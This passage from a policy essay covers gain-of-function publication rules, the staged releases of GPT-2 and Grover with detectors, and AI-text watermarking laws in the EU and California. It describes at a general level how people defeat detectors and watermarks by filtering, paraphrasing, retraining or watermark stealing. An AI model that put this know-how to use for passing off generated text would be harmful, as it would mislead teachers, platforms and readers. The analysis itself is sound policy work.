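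The list of mutations was also incomplete. The two teams found different sets, which suggests that several combinations can let the virus spread between mammals. A wild virus might acquire another one. The NSABB minority worried that attention to the published mutations could distract laboratories from more important changes in wild viruses. They also said that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

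Later practice gives some support to both sides. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rates the pandemic risk of animal flu viruses on ten criteria, including genetic changes, attachment to human-type cells, and spread between laboratory animals. Its scientists also check viruses from human H5N1 cases for changes linked to adaptation to mammals. Surveillance therefore uses the kind of knowledge that Fouchier and Kawaoka sought. However, virologists had identified some of those changes well before 2011, and it is hard to tell what the two papers added.

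H5 vaccine developers seem to have needed the papers less. They mainly choose strains whose surface proteins match the viruses circulating in birds and people, which they can do without knowing how a virus comes to spread through the air. The findings could still influence how much vaccine a government stockpiles, one of the benefits the NSABB majority had in mind.

On this evidence, publishing the details made surveillance somewhat better informed, but that is less than supporters of publication hoped for and well short of a ready defense. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers. This is only mildly reassuring, because the feared event is a rare catastrophe, and fourteen years without one would be likely even if publication had raised the risk.

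### From the manuscript back to the grant

In March 2012 the NSABB itself urged officials to identify problems like those raised by the H5N1 papers early, "rather than after the research has been conducted." Most of the rules that followed apply to decisions about funding research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces them up to 2024.

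| Date | US rule | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research (research open to both good and harmful uses) | Agencies had to review proposals that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven risky outcomes |
| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | Proposals to make H5N1 spread between mammals had to meet seven criteria |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
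| 2017 | Review framework for enhanced pathogens | Reviewers above the funding agency assessed proposals against eight criteria, and the health department ended its pause |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One policy replaced the separate rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Agencies had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
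| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Agencies may not fund such research at all |

"Gain of function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. In this debate it usually means making a pathogen more lethal or more contagious.

Accidents did more than publications to bring about the 2014 pause. Earlier that year, leading US government laboratories had reported sending out live anthrax samples by mistake, finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminating a mild flu strain with H5N1. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research is essential and that laboratories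 can do it safely. They also argued that the risks and benefits are hard to assess in advance because the results are often unexpected. That is a fair objection to falsely precise estimates, but it also weakens their own case, because unexpected results may be more dangerous than anyone anticipated.

Under the 2013 framework, the government would fund the creation of a dangerous virus only if natural evolution could also produce it, a criterion Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Otherwise, the experiment would create a threat that might never have existed, and the knowledge gained would protect people only against the virus the experiment had created. The 2017 framework kept a version of the principle, and Epstein criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping it.

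Another of the 2013 criteria required that researchers expect to share their results broadly. In 2017 the government replaced broad sharing with responsible communication, because sharing results broadly could sometimes make misuse more likely. Both versions made officials think about publication before the work began. Under the 2013 version, an experiment whose results were too dangerous to share did not qualify for funding.

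The main weakness of these rules was that few projects reached the reviewers. The health department considered only four projects in seven years under the 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein suggests that either the professionals misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review.

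### US policy in late 2026

President Trump's May 2025 order led the NIH and other agencies to pause or review projects. According to Huxiu's *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026, in Chinese), 40 projects remained on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis.

On July 20, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and could seriously harm society. Research that might produce such an outcome needs a recommendation from a new independent review body. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up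 to five years.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place, a deadline that passed on November 17, and 180 days in another. Universities and other research institutions also have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up their own review committees.

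Scientists disagree about whether the new rules are too strict or too vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, told reporters the rules could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks they are meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad definitions could stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

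The rules on publication are much weaker than the rules on funding. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Nobody has to supply a detector, vaccine or other defense before a paper appears.

The policy also places few restrictions on AI work. Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the designed organism. A government group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A computational paper that made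 a harm easier could therefore be published without a countermeasure and break none of these rules.

### Deciding before the work starts or after it ends

A funder has to judge research before anyone knows the result, and some virologists complained that they could not "reasonably anticipate" the properties of a virus they had not yet made. Reviewers of a finished paper know the result, but by then the authors, their students, the peer reviewers and perhaps a conference audience in Malta know it too, so review can only limit how much further the knowledge spreads.

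Controls at the funding stage can also prevent harm unrelated to publication. A virus that escapes from a laboratory is just as dangerous if nobody writes a paper about it. The same is true of an AI model stolen from a company's servers before the company announces it. A pairing requirement would not prevent the escape or the theft.

However, controls at the funding stage affect only researchers who need the funder's money. Epstein points out that the US executive branch cannot extend its rules to privately funded biology without authority from Congress. The gap would be wider in AI, where companies pay for much of the most advanced research themselves. A conference or journal can set conditions for company researchers as well as academics, but a company that dislikes them can post the paper on its own website.

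Whichever stage a rule applies to, someone has to decide which work it covers. The four reviews in seven years are a warning for AI conferences that plan to ask authors whether their papers create a new capability for misuse. Authors have reason to answer no, and some will honestly misread the question. The 2026 policy allows random audits of the "no" answers, and a conference could copy this precaution with little effort.

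Vetted access failed in 2012 largely for lack of preparation. The NSABB recommended a restricted version of the papers before any organization had agreed to hold the full one, and the participants in Geneva then had two days to consider an international system. An AI laboratory that may need to share a dangerous method with defenders should find an organization to vet them before it has anything to share. Researchers on AI protein design later showed that this is possible by arranging for an outside body to manage access to their sensitive data.

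Nobody knew how to defend the public against the virus the papers described. A requirement that applies only at publication leaves a team without a defense holding finished work and no acceptable way to publish it. AI funders and laboratories could instead ask for a defense plan in the research proposal. A team that wanted to build a better voice-cloning system would say who would develop the detector, what it would cost, and which banks or phone companies had agreed to test it. If the team could not describe a plausible defense, the funder could pay for work on one first, or decline to fund the cloning system until one existed.

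## GPT-2 and Grover: text generators released with detectors

In 2019, two groups of AI researchers released programs that wrote convincing articles, along with detectors for that text. OpenAI built GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to study how someone might mass-produce fake news. Both are language models, which write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and both are primitive by the standards of 2026. Unlike the virologists of 2011, their developers had a defense to publish.

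### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, and the larger versions wrote more coherently. OpenAI at first released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed.

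| Month in 2019 | Model released | What defenders received |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | No detector |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

The sample texts let defenders train and test detectors on the largest model's writing six months before OpenAI let the public download the model. OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the larger models under legal agreements. One of them, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies.

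OpenAI built the November detector on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyze text rather than write it. In a test on 5,000 web texts and 5,000 GPT-2 texts, each about 350 words long, the detector was right about 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower on shorter texts, at about 90% for 70 words.

These results depended heavily on how GPT-2 chose its words. A user can let the model draw on its whole vocabulary or restrict it to the most likely words. Solaiman and colleagues trained one detector only on text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely. It scored 99% on similar text, but about 50% when GPT-2 used its whole vocabulary, so an attacker could have defeated it by changing one setting. Training on text from a more flexible setting mostly fixed this, giving about 96% accuracy across all the settings tested. An attacker could also evade detection by retraining the generator.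 After the team trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of their earlier detection methods fell to 76%.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the detector's 95% detection rate was too low for it to work alone. It recommends adding human judgment, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an IP address. It also says that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it. A strict pairing requirement would have had to specify whether a countermeasure counts if its developer considers it inadequate on its own.

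OpenAI had other reasons for releasing the full model. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the release seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had also found little sign of misuse. It had monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. People there talked about using GPT-2, especially for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing the code to do it. Most seemed to be reacting to press coverage and knew little about the technology.

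This is reasonable evidence that amateurs were not rushing to misuse the smaller models. It is much weaker evidence about governments and organized criminals, who rarely plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The evidence also can't show whether the delay prevented misuse or few people would have misused the largest model anyway.

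### Why Grover could recognize its own writing

Grover could write a whole news article, including an invented author, from a headline. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, asked people to rate on a three-point scale how trustworthy articles seemed. Human-written propaganda averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewrites of it averaged 2.42.

The team then trained each detector on 5,000 real news articles and 5,000 articles by the largest Grover, and tested it on a mixture of the two. The detectors compared with Grover included other versions of GPT-2, a language model called BERT that analyzes text, and FastText, a simpler program that looks at words and short phrases.

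| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% |

The Grover team concluded that the best defense against text generated by Grover was to use Grover as the detector. Much of its advantage came from size, however, because the largest Grover detector had over four times as many parameters as any rival. Grover led GPT-2 by nine percentage points among models of about 350 million parameters, and by less than four among the smallest versions.

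Zellers and colleagues attribute the advantage to two kinds of trace that a generator leaves in its text. One arises because Grover was trained to continue text written by people, never its own output. When it generates an article, each odd word becomes part of the text it has to continue, so the article drifts further from human writing as it gets longer.

Restricting Grover to likelier words reduces this drift but leaves a different trace. Suppose that at each step Grover can choose only from the most likely words, which together account for 96% of the probability. A person writing the same article would occasionally use a word from the remaining 4%. If each human word independently had a 96% chance of falling in the permitted group, the chance that all *n* words did would be 0.96^*n*, which is less than 2% for 100 words. A long text with none of the rarer words is therefore suspicious,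 but the detector has to identify which words the generator would have excluded. Another copy of Grover does this best, while BERT models language differently and can miss the absence of those words.

The experiment favored Grover's detector, which started from a slightly earlier version of the generator it was trying to catch. A defender facing an unknown model would not have that version. The team also tested a detector trained on at most a few hundred articles by the largest Grover. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, but adding thousands of articles by a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. This supports staged release, because text from a small public model can help defenders prepare for a larger one.

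OpenAI's results partly contradicted the Grover team's conclusion. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. The two teams used different generators and different kinds of text, so neither result supports a general rule. But if a model that doesn't generate text can be the better detector, defenders may need only plenty of samples from a generator, like those OpenAI released in May, rather than the generator itself.

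Researchers can't use samples to study what happens when an attacker retrains the generator or changes its settings. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers argued that studying such attacks properly requires the model's weights. His team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied, a form of structured access, before later making it public. Zellers disliked having set the rules alone and wanted the field to agree on norms, including one discouraging the "premature release of attacks without accompanied defenses."

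### The case against holding back

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, says the two had no previous experience with language modeling. Google provided the cloud computing to train the model, worth about $50,000. The students argued that if they could do this, many other people could too, and that withholding the original would not stop an attacker. They also cited the Grover team's finding that generators help detect generated text.

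The students had adapted code that Grover's developers published to help defenders, and that code made OpenAI's staged release easier to bypass. The students' experience therefore does not show how easily someone could have reproduced GPT-2 if every team had been as cautious as OpenAI.

Groups that can copy a model may also choose not to publish it. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A delay can therefore work for a while if the few groups able to end it all cooperate. A cost of $50,000 is also a serious obstacle for a person who wants to post fake reviews, though not for a government.

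The copy had benefits beyond its use by attackers and defenders. The students also published the web text they had collected to train it. By April 2023, people were downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made a broader case for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that he first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team released CTRL, a model of similar size, he accepted that it had dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares this to information security, where researchers need access to tools to expose malicious uses and guard against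 them.

CTRL could estimate which of its training sources best explained a piece of text, which might have helped defenders. But these estimates did not show whether a machine had written the text, and small edits could change them. For example, adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the list of likely sources.

Socher's argument is most convincing for academics, who often can't afford to train a large model and would otherwise have nothing to study. It is less convincing for the defenders best placed to stop fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe note that companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and could probably develop the relevant knowledge themselves. Smaller groups of attackers usually could not, so if publication mainly supplies what the large platforms already have, it helps those attackers more than the platforms.

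### How attackers can use a public detector

A public detector lets attackers test their texts before sending them. The Grover team tried this by running Grover's articles through its detector and keeping only those that passed. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, these articles were harder to detect unless the detector had trained on many like them.

If a detector catches 95% of an attacker's articles, the attacker can generate 20, discard the 19 that the detector flags and publish the other one. A platform running the same detector would catch none of the published articles. Generating 20 times as much text takes some computing time, but nobody has to write anything.

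Retraining can restore the detector's accuracy, but only after the platform finds many of the articles that got through. If the updated detector is also public, the attacker can then test new articles against it. But Zellers and colleagues found that filtering (generating extra text and selecting the examples hardest to detect) did not work well for very long passages.

A developer can make this harder by giving the detector only to platforms and trusted researchers, and limiting how many texts each can check. Journalists and the public would have to rely on others to check texts. A pairing requirement under which the detector had to be public would rule out this choice.

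### Why a 95% detector can be wrong most of the time

OpenAI's detector scored about 95% on a test in which half the texts came from GPT-2. In practice, the share of AI-written texts (the base rate) may be much lower, which would make a flag less reliable.

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 letters, of which 100 are AI-written. Its detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. It flags 95 of the AI-written letters, but also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so only 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

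The share of the detector's flags that are correct is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate (the share of all texts that are AI-generated), *t* is the share of AI texts it catches and *f* is the share of human texts it wrongly flags.

| AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Base rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 68% |
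| 95% | 5% | 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

When AI text is rare, reducing false flags makes a detector's flags more reliable than catching additional AI text does. If 1% of letters are AI-written, a detector that misses half of them but wrongly flags only one human letter in a thousand is right about 83% of the letters it flags. In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while the methods of the time reached the low to mid 90s at best.

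A platform can also judge an account by all its posts together instead of one at a time. Middlebury's researchers found that Grover missed most text from their retrained versions of GPT-2 but almost never flagged human writing. They reasoned that flags on even 1% or 2% of an account's posts could justify suspicion. Suppose a detector catches 2% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.01% of human text. It would flag about ten of 500 posts by an automated account, while 20 human accounts with 500 posts each would together receive about one flag. This works only if false flags are spread randomly across people, because a person whose ordinary style resembles a model's could receive many.

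The harm a false flag does depends on how people respond to it. A moderator who checks the account's other activity may lose a few minutes, but a teacher who treats the flag as proof may punish an honest student.

### Text detection after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and followed it with a public text detector on January 31, 2023. This detector was far less accurate than the one for GPT-2. In OpenAI's evaluation, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If one text in ten were AI-written, only about 24% of the texts it flagged would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20 because of its "low rate of accuracy," according to a notice added to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

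One likely reason for the difference is that the task had become harder. The 2019 detector had to recognize text from a single model, whose output it had been trained on, while the 2023 detector had to recognize text from several companies' models. OpenAI said it was looking for better methods of identifying where a text came from, which include hidden watermarks.

Universities were already using other detectors on a large scale. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, had run its detector on 65 million essays in three months. If students had written 60 million of those essays without AI, a false-flag rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged 600,000 of them, and a rate of 0.1% would have wrongly flagged 60,000. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of Turnitin's tool.

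Paraphrasing also makes detection harder. Statistical detectors rely on patterns in word choice, and a student can remove those patterns without changing the ideas or structure by rewriting a passage or asking another model to do it. GPT-2's developers had seen a smaller change, in how the same model selected its words, reduce a detector's accuracy from 99% to chance.

The failure of OpenAI's detector in 2023 does not show how well newer detectors work on newer models. A school choosing a detector would need to know how often it falsely flags essays by students like its own, including those writing in a second language. The school would also need results on paraphrased text and on text from models that the developer did not use in training. A single accuracy figure from a test with equal amounts of human and AI text would not be enough to decide whether to accuse a student.

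ChatGPT stayed available after OpenAI withdrew the detector. A pairing requirement that applied only on the day of release would not have covered this. A stricter rule could require a company to repair or replace a failed detector in order to keep offering the model, though this would not have worked for GPT-2 once its weights were public.

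## Laws that make generative AI providers supply a detector

In July 2023, the month OpenAI withdrew its text detector, a group of researchers proposed that the law should require companies to supply one. The group, which included the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made the proposal in a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that advises governments. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) published a revised version that October, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. The European Union and California have since passed laws that each contain part of the proposal.

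### The 2023 proposal

Before releasing a general-purpose generative model for public use, the organization that developed it would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for the model's output. It would also have to let anyone use the detector free of charge. A teacher could upload an essay and receive the probability that the model wrote it, with a margin of error. For a long essay, the tool could flag particular passages, and for a very short text it could return no result.

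The rule would apply only to the few companies that build large models. The many businesses that build products on top of these models would not be covered, because a detector for the underlying model also works on text generated by those products. Models that a client uses only internally would be exempt.

Knott and colleagues thought this was feasible because a developer can change the generator itself. As models write more like people, their output becomes harder to identify from the finished text alone. A developer can avoid this problem by making the model's output recognizable in advance, which nobody else can do.

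One way is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text or image. Another is a log. The developer privately stores everything its model produces, and the detector searches the store as a plagiarism checker would. Logs work better than watermarks on reworded text. Krishna and colleagues (2023), who proposed the method, detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. But a company would have to keep everything its model had helped to write, including medical answers and love letters, and many business customers would refuse to allow that. The proposal also allows classifiers that look for statistical traces without any change to the generator, an approach OpenAI had just tried without success.

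The proposed law would not name any of these methods. It would require only that the detector be reliable against the evasion techniques known at the time, and regulators would decide which error rates were acceptable. This would let the law keep up with technology, but most of the rule's value depends on those error rates, which the law would leave open.

Companies have their own reason to build detectors, because a model that trains indiscriminately on its own output gets worse and developers want to keep such text out of their training data. But this does not give them a reason to share the detectors. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2024) cites a newspaper report that a tool OpenAI had had for two years was 99.9% effective on long enough texts from ChatGPT. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if it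 supported reliable detection and a rival did not. The best argument for making detection a legal duty is probably that a company that acts alone may lose customers, while a law that binds its rivals too removes most of that risk.

### What the EU and California enacted

The EU's duty is in Article 50(2) of its AI Act. Knott and colleagues read amendments the European Parliament adopted in 2023 as referring to their proposal, though they wanted the text to mention a working detector. One of them, Dino Pedreschi, later helped lead the drafting of the marking rules in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which explains how companies can comply.

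California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and amended it in 2025 with a second law, AB 853.

| | 2023 proposal | EU, Article 50(2) | California, SB 942 as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose generative models for public use | Providers of AI systems that generate content, except for minor editing | Makers of publicly accessible generative systems with over a million monthly users or visitors |
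| Type of content | Any, including text | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
| What they must supply | A reliable detector, free to the public | Machine-readable marks that make the output detectable | A free public detector, a hidden mark, and a visible label if the user wants one |
| Start date | None | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026, postponed from January 1 |
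| Maximum penalty | Not specified | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |

The EU's later date comes from a 2026 amendment that gave older systems four extra months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The extension ended three days before Anthropic and OpenAI's latest joint announcement on cryptography, so there has been almost no time to see how regulators will enforce the duty. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the fines that providers now face.

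Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the section on marking. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that this section calls for low error rates and for marks that survive cropping, paraphrasing and deliberate attempts to remove them.

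The 2023 proposal would require companies to demonstrate a detector before releasing a model. Under both laws, a company can release its model without doing so and risk a fine if the marks turn out to be inadequate. The EU also applies its standard only "as far as this is technically feasible," which protects companies from impossible demands but lets them argue, when a mark fails, that a better one wasn't feasible.

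The two laws also leave different gaps. SB 942 lets Californians check whether a company's system made a picture, but not whether it wrote an essay. In the EU, an AI-written essay should carry a mark, but readers may not be able to detect it. Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking the signed labels it attaches to files. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it limits its text detector to approved users such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, along with some businesses that must check their own output. Most people therefore cannot test for the text mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

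Knott and colleagues expected companies to extend EU detection measures to other countries, since a company may use the same model everywhere. Anthropic has extended its watermark beyond the EU because it has no durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI announced its watermark for text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

### How a text watermark works

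A language model often has several good ways to continue a sentence. After "The weather today was cold and," it might write "grey" or "overcast," and it usually picks between them using a random number. A watermark replaces that random number with one that someone with a secret key can recalculate later.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. A simplified version works as follows:

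1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word.
2. The software draws two candidates at random according to those probabilities.
3. It combines the secret key with the few preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
4. It writes the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.
5. To check a text later, someone with the key recalculates the score of each word and counts the ones.

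If the two candidates differ, the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%. In text written without the key, a word scores 1 half the time, so a higher share of 1s is evidence of the watermark. The real method uses more candidates and several rounds, which makes the watermark easier to detect.

When only one word fits, both candidates are the same, so the software can't use the choice to mark the text. After "2 + 2 =", for example, the model will write "4" whatever the key is. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than a short story. If Claude just corrects the grammar in a person's letter, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for a detector to find it.

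The watermark should not make the writing worse, because both candidates come from the model's own probabilities and the scores don't depend on their meaning. Google tested this by watermarking some of the answers its Gemini model gave to users, and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of the watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

### Length, editing and forgery

The simplified method shows why length matters so much. The figures below assume that the model had a real choice at each counted word and that a rewritten word scores 1 half the time.

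| Words with a real choice | Share rewritten | Expected ones | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 15 | 2% |
| 200 | None | 150 | Less than one in a billion |
| 200 | Half | 125 | 0.03% |
| 200 | Four-fifths | 110 | 9% |

A long text can lose half its original wording and still give strong evidence, but a short one gives weak evidence even if unedited. Actual editing weakens the evidence more than the table suggests, because each score depends on the preceding words and changing one word can also spoil the check on the next few.

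The drafters of the EU code discussed the problem of short texts with major providers and set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Many product reviews, social media posts and fraudulent text messages are shorter than that.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but rewriting every word will. It says paraphrasing, translation and mixing with other text can also remove the mark. On six older Claude models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. The same kind of change defeated one of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors in 2019.

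Anthropic does not say in either of its two explanations how often the detector misses marked text or flags unmarked text. Without those figures, a school with access to the detector cannot work out how much a positive result should count against a student. The law could reasonably require companies to publish these error rates, broken down by length and type of text, since they reveal nothing about the key.

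Images leave more room for a watermark because they contain a lot of detail that viewers won't notice, but a determined attacker can still defeat it. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built *UnMarker*, a general-purpose removal tool that needs neither the watermark's key nor access to a detector. It reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%.

An attacker may also want to add a watermark, for example to discredit a genuine document by making it look AI-written. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) sent a watermarked model many requests and studied its answers to learn which words the key made more likely. They could then forge or remove the watermarks of several leading text schemes for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. Claude uses a different family of schemes, so the result does not show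 that its watermark is equally easy to forge.

Translation can also produce a misleading watermark, without any technical skill. Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Someone could have Claude translate a politician's speech and then present the marked translation as proof that AI wrote the speech. A student who wrote an essay in Spanish and used Claude to translate it into English could face the same false accusation. Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, and anyone using the detector to accuse a person would have to take that into account.

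### One detector for each company

The key to Claude's watermark can't be used to detect text from ChatGPT or Gemini. A teacher checking an essay would have to run it through every major company's detector, and even if none of them flagged it, that would not prove a person wrote it.

Knott and colleagues suggested a single tool that would send each text to the detectors of the most popular models and combine the results. A few companies have most of the users, so the tool would not need many detectors. The EU code gives companies until February 2, 2027, to make their detection systems work together. They can offer access through a standard interface, join a shared detection service, or mark the content with a publicly readable signpost that could direct people to the right detector.

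Checking a human text with several detectors also raises the chance that it will be wrongly flagged. If each of ten detectors wrongly flags one human text in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will flag about 1% of human texts. A school that checked 5,000 honest essays would then get about 50 false flags, instead of about five from one detector. Lawmakers should therefore consider how many detectors people will use together when setting the error rate allowed for each company.

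### Whether everyone should have the detector

Publishing a watermark's method helps attackers less than publishing Grover's detector did, because they still lack the key. Letting them use the detector is riskier. They could reword a text until the detector stopped flagging it, or send thousands of slightly different texts to learn how it scores them. Companies therefore have a security reason to restrict access, but doing so also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the detectors fail, which could embarrass the companies.

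California's law requires companies to make the detector public but lets them set reasonable limits to address demonstrable risks to their systems. That seems a better starting point than approving each user in advance. A company could let anyone check a few texts a day, which would be enough for most readers but too few for someone trying to work out the watermark's key, and give newspapers and researchers higher limits. This would allow some extra evasion by patient attackers, but most of them could also remove the watermark by paraphrasing the text with another model.

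Knott and colleagues argue that giving people access to a detector is not enough, because some of the organizations that spread AI content have little reason to check for it. They expect schools and many businesses to use a reliable detector voluntarily. They would legally require social media companies to check everything users post, label what is AI-generated, and remove networks of fake accounts that use it for a common purpose. Newspapers and broadcasters would have at least a moral duty to check what they publish, and search engines would label or demote sites full of undisclosed AI text. If detectors stopped working, these companies would have to tell the public, so that people would not assume an unlabeled article was written by a human.

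California has adopted a narrower version of this idea in AB 853, which from January 1, 2027 requires large online platforms to look for standard provenance data, a record of where a file came from, and to show users what they find. Users can then see this information on the platform where they see the content. The requirement will not help with ordinary text pasted into a post, because it depends on data attached to a file.

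### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the step that selects each word and can add a watermark there. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model with software that leaves out the watermarking step. The company also can't log what other people's copies produce, because it never sees that output. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, but a user can train the model further, which may weaken or remove the watermark.

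The 2023 proposal would also apply to open-weight models, though Knott and colleagues accepted that enforcement would be harder. They noted that most such models are modified versions of a few well-known ones. If the original developers included a watermark and a license that prohibited removing it, many later versions would keep it. Developers could also make the watermarking code hard to remove, and regulators could watch for unmarked models that became popular. These measures would not stop a state-backed propaganda group from using a private copy, and the proposal leaves such groups to the police.

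By 2024 Knott and colleagues had gone further and called for laws against releasing the weights of the most capable new models. Such a ban would protect detection, but academics would lose models they can study in detail, and smaller companies would depend more on a few large ones. Weights already on the internet would stay there. Better detection alone seems too small a benefit to justify the ban, so the argument for it has to rest mainly on other dangers of open models.

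The EU's code takes a milder approach. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* describes a draft that expected developers to build marking into a model before putting it on the market. From January 2027, California will also prohibit websites that distribute models from knowingly offering a generative system for download if it does not place the disclosures that SB 942 calls for. Such websites are few and easy to find, so this may work better than a license that nobody checks, but a determined user will still be able to get a model that doesn't mark its output from elsewhere.

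### What catching careless users achieves

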